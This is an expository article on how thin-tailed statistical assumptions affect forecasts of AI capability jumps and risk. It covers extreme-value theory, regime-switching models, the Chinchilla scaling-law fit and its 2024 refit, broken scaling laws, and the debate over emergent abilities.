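# Thin-tailed statistical assumptions in forecasting AI capability jumps and risk

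## Thin tails, heavy tails and changes of regime

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence start from past measurements, such as the scores of successive models on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or the change in performance as developers use more computing power for training. Researchers fit a smooth curve to these points, extend it to a later date or a larger model, and draw a band around it to allow for error. Estimates of risk often use the same method, replacing the score with the rate of some misbehaviour or the damage from an accident. The width of the band, and so the estimated probability of a surprise, depends on how far forecasters assume an observation can stray from the curve. They usually assume, often without saying so, that deviations are small, independent of one another and roughly Gaussian (distributed in a bell curve).

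The tail of a distribution is its outer part, where the extreme values lie. In a thin-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls at least as fast as an exponential. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so a few observations can dominate a total. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates the contrast with weight and wealth: nobody weighs more than ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion. A forecaster who assumes thin tails for a heavy-tailed quantity will underestimate how often extreme values occur. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake, because a badly chosen scale or an overlooked change in the trend can make thin-tailed data look heavy-tailed.

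### Four distributions and one worked example

The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), where x is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Because x is squared, the probability of a departure at least as large as x falls by a larger factor with each further standard deviation. It falls by a factor of seven from one standard deviation to two, and by a factor of about 110 from four to five. In an exponential distribution, this probability falls by the same factor at every equal step, which makes it the boundary case between thin and heavy tails, though it still counts as thin-tailed.

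The Pareto distribution is clearly heavy-tailed. Above some minimum value m, the probability of exceeding x is (m/x)^α. Doubling x divides that probability by 2^α whatever the starting value, so larger events matter at every scale. The Student-t distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped like a Gaussian in the middle, but its tails behave like a Pareto's. Its one parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, corresponds to α, and as ν grows the distribution approaches the Gaussian. A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is Gaussian. Its tail falls faster than any power of x but more slowly than any exponential, so it is also heavy-tailed, though less so than the Pareto or the Student-t.

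Suppose a new model lands four standard deviations above or below the fitted curve. If the residuals (the gaps between the observations and the curve) are Gaussian, one at least that large occurs about once in 15,800 observations, and the forecaster would reasonably conclude that something has changed. If the residuals follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, one at least that large occurs about once in 160 observations. The unscaled distribution has a variance of ν/(ν − 2) = 3, and dividing the variable by √3 gives it the Gaussian's variance of 1, so four standard deviations correspond to a t value of 4√3, or about 6.9.

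| Residual at least this large, either way | Gaussian | Student-t, three degrees of freedom, same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 22 | 1 in 25 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 370 | 1 in 72 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 160 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 530 |

The Gaussian and the Student-t give nearly the same probability of a residual beyond two standard deviations, with the Gaussian's slightly larger. Both will therefore pass a check that about 95% of past residuals fall within two standard deviations. Thirty independent residuals from the Student-t have about a five in six chance of including none beyond four standard deviations, so a short record without outliers is weak evidence for a thin tail.

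Tail shape also determines how a large total arises. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares two separate three-sigma events (sigma is the standard deviation) with a single six-sigma event. Under a Gaussian, the one-sided probability is about 1.8 in a million for the pair and about one in a billion for the single event, so an extreme sum almost always consists of several moderate contributions. Under the Student-t distribution in the table, the single event is instead about twenty times as likely as the pair.

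### Extreme-value theory and the tail index

Thirty data points are too few to check a one-in-a-million probability directly. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and of values above a high threshold, partly overcomes this limit. It shows that the extremes of very different distributions share a small family of limiting shapes, roughly as the central limit theorem does for averages.

One of its two main results concerns block maxima. Divide the observations into blocks of n, for instance the daily temperatures of each year, and keep only the largest value in each block. Subtract a constant and divide by another, both chosen to suit n. If the rescaled maximum settles into a stable distribution at all as n grows, then its cumulative distribution must, up to location and scale, have the form

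exp{−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)}.

This is the generalized extreme value distribution. In their university text *Extreme Values*, Smith and Weissman credit Fisher and Tippett with first stating the result and Gnedenko with rigorously proving it.

The other result uses more of the data. Choose a high threshold u, keep every observation above it, and study the excess, i.e. the amount by which each one passes u. For a high enough threshold,

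probability that the excess is greater than y ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. This is the generalized Pareto distribution, and its ξ is the same number as in the formula for maxima. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, turned the approximation into a method for estimating the probability of future extremes, under a condition that holds for all common continuous distributions. Counts are another matter. Smith and Weissman warn that discrete distributions such as the Poisson are typically too lumpy for the smooth limits to exist.

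ξ is the tail index. When ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power law, x^(−1/ξ); a Pareto with exponent α has ξ = 1/α, and the Student-t with three degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/3. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum at σ/|ξ| above the threshold. The variance is infinite when ξ is above 1/2, and the mean is also infinite when ξ is above 1, which matters for expected losses.

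Small differences in ξ have large effects once a forecast goes well beyond the data. If observations exceed a level one-hundredth as often as they exceed the threshold, that level lies 2.7σ above the threshold when ξ is −1/4, 4.6σ when ξ is zero, and 10.9σ when ξ is 1/3. For a level exceeded one ten-thousandth as often as the threshold, the distances are 3.6σ, 9.2σ and about 62σ.

Estimating ξ is hard because only the few largest observations carry information about it. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) describe a trade-off in choosing how many to use, since using too many lets ordinary values bias the estimate and using too few lets chance dominate it. They also point out that regions without data contain no information, so every extrapolation needs an extra assumption. The standard guarantees for machine learning assume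 that data are bounded or have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that the future resembles the training data. Outside those conditions, AI weather models generalise less well than physical models to record-breaking events. Extreme-value theory still needs an assumption, but a milder one about the tail of the distribution instead of a strong one about the whole.

The limiting value of ξ does not separate all heavy-tailed distributions from thin-tailed ones. The Gaussian, which is thin-tailed, and the lognormal, which is heavy-tailed, both have a limit of zero, and both approach it very slowly. By Smith and Weissman's approximation, the largest of a thousand Gaussian values behaves as if ξ were about −0.1, so a fitted model will tend to imply an upper limit that does not exist. The largest of a thousand lognormal values (with the logarithm's standard deviation set to 1) behaves as if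 ξ were about 0.22, and the largest of a million as if it were about 0.17. An estimate of 0.2 from a modest sample is therefore consistent with either a lognormal tail or a true power law.

The other trap is a popular estimator of ξ, which Smith and Weissman trace to Hill and to Weissman. It divides each exceedance by the threshold and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Every ratio is greater than 1, so the estimate is positive whatever the data. The method works well for measuring how heavy a tail is when there are independent grounds for thinking it heavy, but it can't show whether the tail is heavy in the first place.

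### The same data on different scales

Whether a quantity has a thin or heavy tail can depend on the scale used to measure it. A benchmark score cannot be heavy-tailed because it only runs from 0 to 100%, but its logit, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, has no upper limit. A rise from 90% to 99% is nine percentage points and a rise from 99% to 99.9% is only 0.9, but on the logit scale the two rises are nearly equal, at 2.4 and 2.3.

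The same systems can have different values of the tail shape parameter ξ depending on how their scores are expressed. As an artificial example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score has ξ = −1. Its logit has tails that fall off like an exponential, with ξ = 0. The odds, or ratio of successes to failures, exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x), which is a power-law tail with ξ = 1.

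For AI the choice of scale is seldom obvious. A benchmark distinguishes models only over a limited range of difficulty, and near its maximum score even a large advance changes the result very little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of two OpenAI models, o1-high and o3-high, that would probably both ace WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The paper therefore estimates a single capability scale from many benchmarks. The choice of scale also matters for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model has a certain predicted chance of success, usually 50%. The time horizon grows roughly exponentially, so analysts fit its logarithm. If the residuals are Gaussian on that scale, the errors in hours are lognormal and hence heavy-tailed. The same errors are then thin-tailed in logarithms and heavy-tailed in hours,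 so a claim that progress is "heavy-tailed" means little without the scale.

### Where a thin tail can enter a forecast

The tail assumption enters most simply through measurement noise. A score averages over a finite number of tasks, and a second run, or different instructions to the model, will give a somewhat different number. Fitting a curve by least squares amounts to assuming Gaussian noise, since it penalises each residual by its square. A residual of four standard deviations therefore counts sixteen times as much as a residual of one. Under maximum likelihood with the rescaled Student-t, it would count about four times as much. The assumption therefore affects how far a single odd measurement shifts the fitted curve and every later forecast, even though the noise has nothing to do with progress.

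The distribution of capability gains between releases has its own tail, separate from that of measurement error. A measurement error disappears when somebody repeats the measurement, but a real gain carries over into every later model. If gains are thin-tailed, an unusually good year will generally contain several good releases. If they are heavy-tailed, a single release may account for most of the year's progress, and the average of past gains is a poor guide to the next one. Measurement error and real gains are easy to confuse when a fitted trend combines them in one residual.

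The curve that links ability to success contains a third, implicit assumption. Analysts often use the logistic curve, on which the probability of failure is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the margin of the model's ability over the difficulty of the task. When ability is well above difficulty, each extra unit of ability cuts failures by a factor of about e, so the tail is exponential. An S-shaped curve built from the Cauchy distribution (a Student-t with one degree of freedom) can have the same slope at the midpoint but a much heavier tail. At a margin of six units, the logistic curve gives one failure in about 400 attempts and the Cauchy curve gives one in 15. Data from tasks near the limit of a model's ability hardly distinguish the two curves, but a forecast of very high reliability depends on which one is right.

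Forecasts also need to account for uncertainty about the model itself. An error band usually takes the fitted curve and the fitted size of the noise as given, which makes it too narrow when both come from a handful of points. Statisticians have long known how to correct for this. If a forecaster estimates the mean and variance of a Gaussian from four observations, the proper distribution for the fifth, in units of its estimated error, is a Student-t with three degrees of freedom. The forecast should therefore have heavy tails even though the observations come from a thin-tailed distribution. Doubt about the form of the curve widens the spread further, and no formula determines by how much.

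The size of losses can be heavy-tailed even if nothing about capability is. Smith and Weissman describe an oil company's insurance claims over fifteen years, 393 after grouping. The largest made up 26% of the total and the ten largest 55%, which they call fairly typical of insurance data. With such data, as with AI incidents, analysts have to decide whether to exclude the largest cases as outliers. Doing so when estimating total harm would leave out most of the harm.

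These assumptions are separate, and evidence about one rarely settles another. Repeated runs of a benchmark can establish that its noise is thin-tailed, but they aren't evidence about the size of the next advance. Similarly, a smooth history of capability gains doesn't establish how damages are distributed.

### Jumps, trend breaks and regimes

A large residual may come from a change in the process that generates the data rather than from the tail of a fixed distribution. The change could be a jump, which is a one-off shift in the level of a capability measure, after which the old rate of growth may resume. It could also be a trend break, which is a lasting change in the rate of growth. Suppose a measure has been rising by one unit a year and a new model appears half a unit above the trend line. The result at release is consistent with a jump of half a unit, but also with growth having doubled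 six months earlier. Two years later, models will still be half a unit above the old line if there was a jump and the old growth rate resumed, but two and a half units above it if growth doubled.

An extreme result in athletics can be better explained by a change of regime than by the tail of the old distribution. Smith and Weissman recount that in 1993 several Chinese runners broke world records by large margins, one of them taking more than 16 seconds off the women's record for 3,000 metres. Statisticians asked how probable so large an improvement was, given the records of earlier years and given that a new record occurred. Their analyses strengthened the case that the performances were very unusual, but direct evidence of illegal drug use became public only many years later. The calculation could show that the old distribution fitted badly, but it could not by itself identify the cause.

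Economists have a standard tool for such changes, the regime-switching model. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, let the average growth rate of a series shift occasionally between discrete values. In its simplest form the model is

y(t) = c(s) + φ·y(t − 1) + ε(t),

where y(t) is growth in period t, φ carries over part of the previous period's growth, and ε(t) is Gaussian noise. The constant c(s) takes one value in regime 1 and another in regime 2. In each period there is a fixed probability of moving from the current regime to the other. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the analyst has to infer it from the data.

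An analyst can infer the current regime by updating its probability after each observation. Suppose average growth is 0 in a slow regime and 3 in a fast one, both with noise of standard deviation 1 and no carry-over between periods. The chance of switching from slow to fast is 5% per period, and the chance of switching back is 20%. The analyst starts out certain that the regime is slow, then observes growth of 2. That value is about four and a half times as likely in the fast regime, but because switches are rare, the probability of being in that regime rises only to 19%. A second observation of 2 raises it to 52%, and a third to 78%. Under a thin-tailed model with a single trend, each of the three observations would have counted as a chance deviation of two standard deviations.

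Hamilton applied the method to postwar US real gross national product and found recurrent switches between positive and negative growth. A typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output. This connects the two kinds of change, because a temporary switch in growth regime leaves a lasting jump in the level, while a permanent switch is a trend break.

A simpler alternative is to wait until a break is visible and then refit the curve with a new constant. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, grants that this may improve later forecasts but finds it unsatisfactory as an account of how the data arose. Nobody could have predicted the change with certainty, so a complete model has to give a probability to such changes, including future ones. AI forecasts often omit this probability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds progress of 0.55 units a year on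 its capability scale and extends the line to project a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. The paper calls this extrapolation naive and says it could fail if the drivers of the trend slow down or AI systems speed up AI research. Either would be a trend break, which a wider Gaussian band around the same line would represent poorly.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) comes closer to describing regimes. It splits measured capability into a base component and a component for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper compares three link functions, the curves that turn its underlying terms into a capability figure, and an S-shaped one has by far the smallest squared error on past data. When extended forward, that version levels off, while METR's exponential keeps climbing. The fit was measured on the same data used to estimate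 it, from a limited number of models, so it is weak evidence for a plateau outside those data. The decomposition is more useful because it makes the forecast depend on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will come. In Hamilton's terms, the chance of such a breakthrough is the probability of a switch, and the data contain one past example from which to estimate it.

Regimes and heavy tails are easy to confuse because a mixture of thin-tailed regimes can look like a heavy tail. If residuals are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in 98% of periods and 5 in the other 2%, departures of at least four overall standard deviations occur about once in 150 periods, almost exactly as often as under the Student-t of the worked example. The two distributions differ greatly further into the tail, where few data sets reach. Departures of at least twenty standard deviations occur once in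 19,000 periods under the Student-t but about once in 44 million under the mixture, because the mixture's far tail is Gaussian.

The timing of extreme gains is usually a better guide than their size to whether they come from a heavy tail or a change of regime. If gains are independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, the extremes occur at random times, and the best forecast after a large gain is an ordinary one. If regimes last for several periods, the extremes cluster, so a large gain makes another more likely. Telling the two apart takes a fair number of observations after a large gain, and preferably more than one such gain. Hamilton notes that most series contain few transitions between regimes, which makes the factors behind a switch hard to estimate. The usual likelihood-ratio test for a second regime is also not valid, because the switching probabilities it uses have no true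 value if there is only one regime.

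## Scaling laws: smooth training loss, uneven gains on tasks

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small, cheap training runs, then use it to plan a large run that they can usually afford only once. Most scaling laws predict the model's loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

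Training loss falls so regularly as models grow that it looks fairly safe to assume small, well-behaved errors when predicting it. Scores on particular tasks, such as arithmetic or multiple-choice exams, change much less regularly. Forecasting a future model's abilities requires predicting loss from resources and then task performance from loss, and most of the difficulty is in the second step.

### The Chinchilla formula and the Huber loss

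The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of data. With α at about 0.34, doubling the number of parameters divides the second term by about 1.27.

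Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. The best N grows as compute raised to the power a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is one half, and model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues used this formula and two other methods to plan Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

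The power laws in this formula describe the curve and have no bearing on the errors around it. A loss curve can follow a power law exactly while its residuals are Gaussian. The assumption about errors enters through the method of fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues took r, the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss, which for small values is the proportional error. They then minimised the sum of a penalty known as the Huber loss:

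H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ.

They set δ to 0.001, so errors below 0.1% count by their square, as in least squares, and larger errors count roughly in proportion to their size. An error of 10% counts about 200 times as much as an error of 0.1%, whereas under least squares it would count 10,000 times as much. An observation's influence on the fitted curve depends on the slope of its penalty, which stops growing at δ, so a run that misses the curve by 10% influences the fit no more than one that misses by 0.2%.

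Every penalty of this kind corresponds to a probability distribution for the errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) give the distribution for the Huber loss, H(r), whose density is proportional to e^(−H(r)), apart from a scale factor. It is Gaussian in the middle and exponential further out, so it is still thin-tailed. The Huber loss works well for keeping a few odd runs from distorting a curve, but it doesn't estimate how often the next large run will miss the curve.

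Discounting outliers can also hide a real change in the trend. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a larger δ made the formula fit the small runs too closely and predict the large ones poorly. The runs with less compute had larger residuals, and the Huber loss in effect treated them as outliers. But these residuals may not have been chance errors. The team also noticed that the lowest loss achievable for each amount of compute does not quite follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, so projections from small models differ from projections from large ones. They left this curvature for future work. Discounting the old, small runs did little harm here. But if the relationship changed at the top of the compute range, the first few runs to show the change would also look like outliers, and the same method would discount them.

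### The refit of 2024

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the runs from a published figure, using each point's position for model size and compute, and its colour for loss. After dropping five outliers, they got clearly different values.

| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
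|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The two formulas are hard to tell apart within the range of the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both give a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla itself, the original gives 1.92 and the refit 1.97. That gap is about a third of the refit's loss above E at this size. The practical advice differs more. At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula implies about 70 training tokens per parameter and the refit about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used and that their other two methods supported.

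The original paper reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, about fifty times the width of the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

This false precision came from how the formula was fitted, not from the tail of the errors. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber loss over runs instead of summing it, which made the loss so small that their optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum. It also stopped early each time they refitted the formula to estimate the uncertainty, so the parameters barely moved and the interval came out far too narrow. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate, inflating the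 data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The five dropped runs are more directly relevant to tails. They had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and the losses in that group were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute, for unknown reasons. Adding them back raises B from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, and raises β to 0.45. The Huber loss does not prevent this, because it limits the effect of a large residual but not the leverage of a run with an unusual combination of N and D. Leaving the five runs out is reasonable for planning a normal training run, because the exponent a hardly changes, but they would be among the most informative points for estimating how often training goes badly wrong.

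### What an interval from resampling covers

Besiroglu and colleagues calculated their standard errors by bootstrapping. They drew a random sample of 240 from their 240 runs, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the fitted parameters estimates how much they would vary if somebody repeated all the experiments.

Each bootstrap sample contains only runs from the original range, and every refit uses the same formula. Suppose loss stops following the formula at ten times the largest compute in the data. No sample contains a run of that size, so the interval is as wide as it would be if the formula held forever. More runs within the original range would narrow the interval without making the change any less likely. The interval is therefore conditional on the formula continuing to hold, and a forecaster has to account separately for the probability that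 it does not.

Even if the formula is right, the data may not determine its parameters well enough for a long extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard Chinchilla procedure to four published sets of training runs and searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The estimated compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

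Part of this spread came from poor optimisation. To measure how much, Mlodozeniec and Frei divided the parameter space into boxes, calculated the lowest error that any fit within each box could have, and discarded the boxes that could not contain the best fit. The usual fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimisation does not remove the problem. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible error still disagreed by a factor of 75.

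These factors are smaller in units of loss. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 49 times as much compute, so a factor of 14 to 146 in compute corresponds to a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.4 in that part of the loss. The range of equally good fits is also not a probability interval, because it doesn't show which curves are more likely.

A more direct test is to fit the formula without the largest runs and then try to predict them. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, did this with the original Chinchilla data. The formula described all the runs well, including the largest, when it was fitted to all of them. When they fitted it only to small runs and tested it on runs with 50 times as much compute, its predictions were noticeably worse, and they worsened further as the gap in compute grew.

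Li and Maddison's own model treats training as a series of noisy steps down a simple curved surface. It includes a term, missing from the Chinchilla formula, for the noise that comes from updating a model on small batches of data. In their experiments, on models of up to 2 billion parameters, it extrapolated better than the Chinchilla formula at compute budgets up to 1,000 times those used to fit it. It did so using only Gaussian noise. At least in these experiments, then, the large errors seem to have come from an incomplete formula, and adding a heavy-tailed distribution around the Chinchilla formula would have been the wrong fix.

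### Scaling laws with breaks

Some curves change slope partway. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With a single break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f),

where x is the resource and y the measure of performance, for example the error rate. On logarithmic axes, the part of y above its limit a falls with slope c₀ well before the break and c₀ + c₁ well after it. The break is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Each further break adds another factor of the same form. Since c₁ can be negative, the curve can also flatten or turn back up, which the Chinchilla formula does not allow.

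Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on a public collection of scaling data. It gave the best extrapolation on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula came first on 14% and 10%. The extrapolations were tested on points left out of the fit. A good fit to past data would mean little, because with enough breaks the formula can fit almost any smooth curve. In most of these cases, though, the data used for fitting already contained at least part of the break.

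Predicting a break from earlier points is much harder. For a sharp break with f = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.25, the curve at half the scale of the break is only about 0.002% below the old power law, far less than the usual difference between training runs. At twice the scale of the break, it is 16% below. Caballero and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The curve broke at around 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. On a simulated curve without noise, they still needed data up to 415, almost exactly at the break. They conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a further sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

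A broken scaling law describes past breaks better than it forecasts new ones, because it contains a fixed number of breaks. The analyst chooses that number by checking which one best predicts the largest runs available. Hamilton's regime-switching model, by contrast, assigns a probability to the next switch. A forecaster could try to estimate a similar probability by counting breaks per tenfold increase in scale across many past curves, but most curves contain very few breaks, and past tasks may not resemble future ones.

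Training loss itself sometimes needs more than one power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits it with

L(C) = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f),

where C is compute, and calls this a broken power law too. It is a more restrictive formula than Caballero's. As long as b and e are positive, the term with the smaller exponent gradually takes over, so the decline can slow but can never speed up. An analyst who uses it has allowed for a disappointing break and ruled out a pleasant one, perhaps without intending to.

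### Are sudden new abilities an artefact of the metric?

On some tasks, small models score close to zero or no better than guessing, while larger ones suddenly do well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argues that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities, and that further scaling might therefore produce more of them. If so, forecasts of task scores have to allow for jumps even when the loss falls smoothly.

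*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts the argument, the probability of a correct answer can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score jumps. When Schaeffer and his colleagues plotted the same results with continuous metrics, most of the curves became smooth.

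For example, suppose that a model succeeds at a 20-step task only if it gets every step right, that errors at different steps are independent, and that each new model has half the error rate per step of the one before. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of success is p^20.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task | −ln(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% | 10.2 |
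| 2 | 80% | 1.2% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 90% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 95% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 97.5% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 98.75% | 78% | 0.25 |

Accuracy per step improves by less with each generation, yet success on the whole task rises from almost zero for the second model to 60% for the fifth. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and the second would do so about one time in three. An analyst who saw only those two scores would have little reason to expect the later models' success rates. A forecaster could calculate the last column from the accuracy per step, and its values would be easy to extrapolate because they roughly halve with each generation.

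The same arithmetic turns a small Gaussian error in predicted accuracy per step into a large error in the predicted success rate, even without a heavy tail. If the predicted accuracy per step is 95%, give or take one percentage point, the predicted success rate ranges from 29% to 44%.

The leap still matters even if a different metric shows smooth improvement. Someone who needs all 20 steps done correctly goes from a useless model to a useful one within a few generations. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and his co-authors did not object to all-or-nothing metrics as such. They argued that if a continuous metric makes the gain foreseeable, the gain was not unpredictable.

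The example also depends heavily on errors being independent. If a model instead gets every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the other 10%, its accuracy per step is still 90%, but it completes 90% of the tasks rather than 12%. So to predict success on long tasks, a forecaster has to know how errors cluster as well as the accuracy per step.

Several researchers have replied that some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size. With the data, tokenisation and architecture held fixed, models of different sizes but equal loss performed equally well on tasks. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. If that holds generally,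 forecasters could predict when a model will cross a known threshold, since loss is predictable. But they could not discover the threshold by extrapolating the scores of models that had not reached it.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) raises a mathematical objection. It describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric does not give a model with too few layers this ability. Real thresholds can therefore exist, but the result does not show how many of the tasks people care about have one.

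*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations, and concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Many of these transitions, however, occurred during a single model's training. Such transitions are weaker evidence about jumps between model generations, because a model can learn something suddenly during training even if the final performance of successively larger models improves smoothly.

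The objection about metrics has held up well as a first check, and a claim of emergence based only on an exact-match score deserves little weight. But the objection does not justify assuming that every task improves smoothly under the right metric. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8% of the tasks with the most abrupt gains in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, remained emergent.

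### Two clusters of results at the same scale

Most scaling plots show a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with 200 different random seeds at each size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

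At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters. In some runs the model learned a method that carried over to longer numbers, and the other runs mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the mean accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one. A researcher with one run per size usually gets a result close to the most common one, and so sees a sudden breakthrough.

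Suppose that 30% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. A plot with a single run at each size has a 42% chance of showing a jump from failure to success, a 28% chance of showing failure at both sizes, an 18% chance of showing success at both, and a 12% chance of showing the larger model doing worse than the smaller one. Researchers who each plot one run per size could therefore report different scaling trends for the same task in good faith.

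A mean with a Gaussian error band describes such results badly. If 60% of runs score about 95% and the rest about 5%, the mean is 59% and the standard deviation is 44 percentage points. No run scores near 59%, and a band of two standard deviations around the mean extends from −29% to 147%, well beyond the possible scores. A heavy-tailed Student-t distribution would not help, because it also peaks in the middle, where there are no runs. A useful forecast would give both the probability that a run lands in the upper cluster and the expected score if it does.

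Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had produced the clusters. They replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and still found two clusters. However, success became possible abruptly. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, and successful runs first appeared when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another) per layer. Most runs did not succeed until the models were well past these sizes, so a plot with one run per size would usually have shown this change at too large a model size.

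Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so the team approximated it with two small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times for each setting, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. With 5% exam questions in the mix, most of the 500-million-parameter models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10% exam questions. The probabilities that models assigned to the right answer showed the same grouping, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a single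 peak (p < 0.001).

The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds, by contrast, had a single, smooth and nearly symmetric peak. A thin-tailed error model may therefore be adequate for the loss of these models but badly wrong for their exam scores, and checking the residuals of the loss would not reveal the problem.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the largest models. The addition models were tiny, and the Qwen experiment reset only part of each network. Much of the split on MMLU also came from whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a minor skill for a modern system. In both experiments, larger models mostly ended up in the successful cluster. The clusters matter for abilities only just within a model's reach, which are the ones that forecasts of new capabilities are about. Developers rarely train a frontier model (one of the most capable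 of its time) more than once, so hardly anyone can observe the spread at that scale.

### How often are task scores predictable?

Gadre and colleagues (2024) reported that average performance on tasks follows predictably from training loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined that study's 46 tasks individually. They counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a linear function of the loss after a simple transformation, such as an exponential. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, were predictable. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve with a sudden improvement in the middle.

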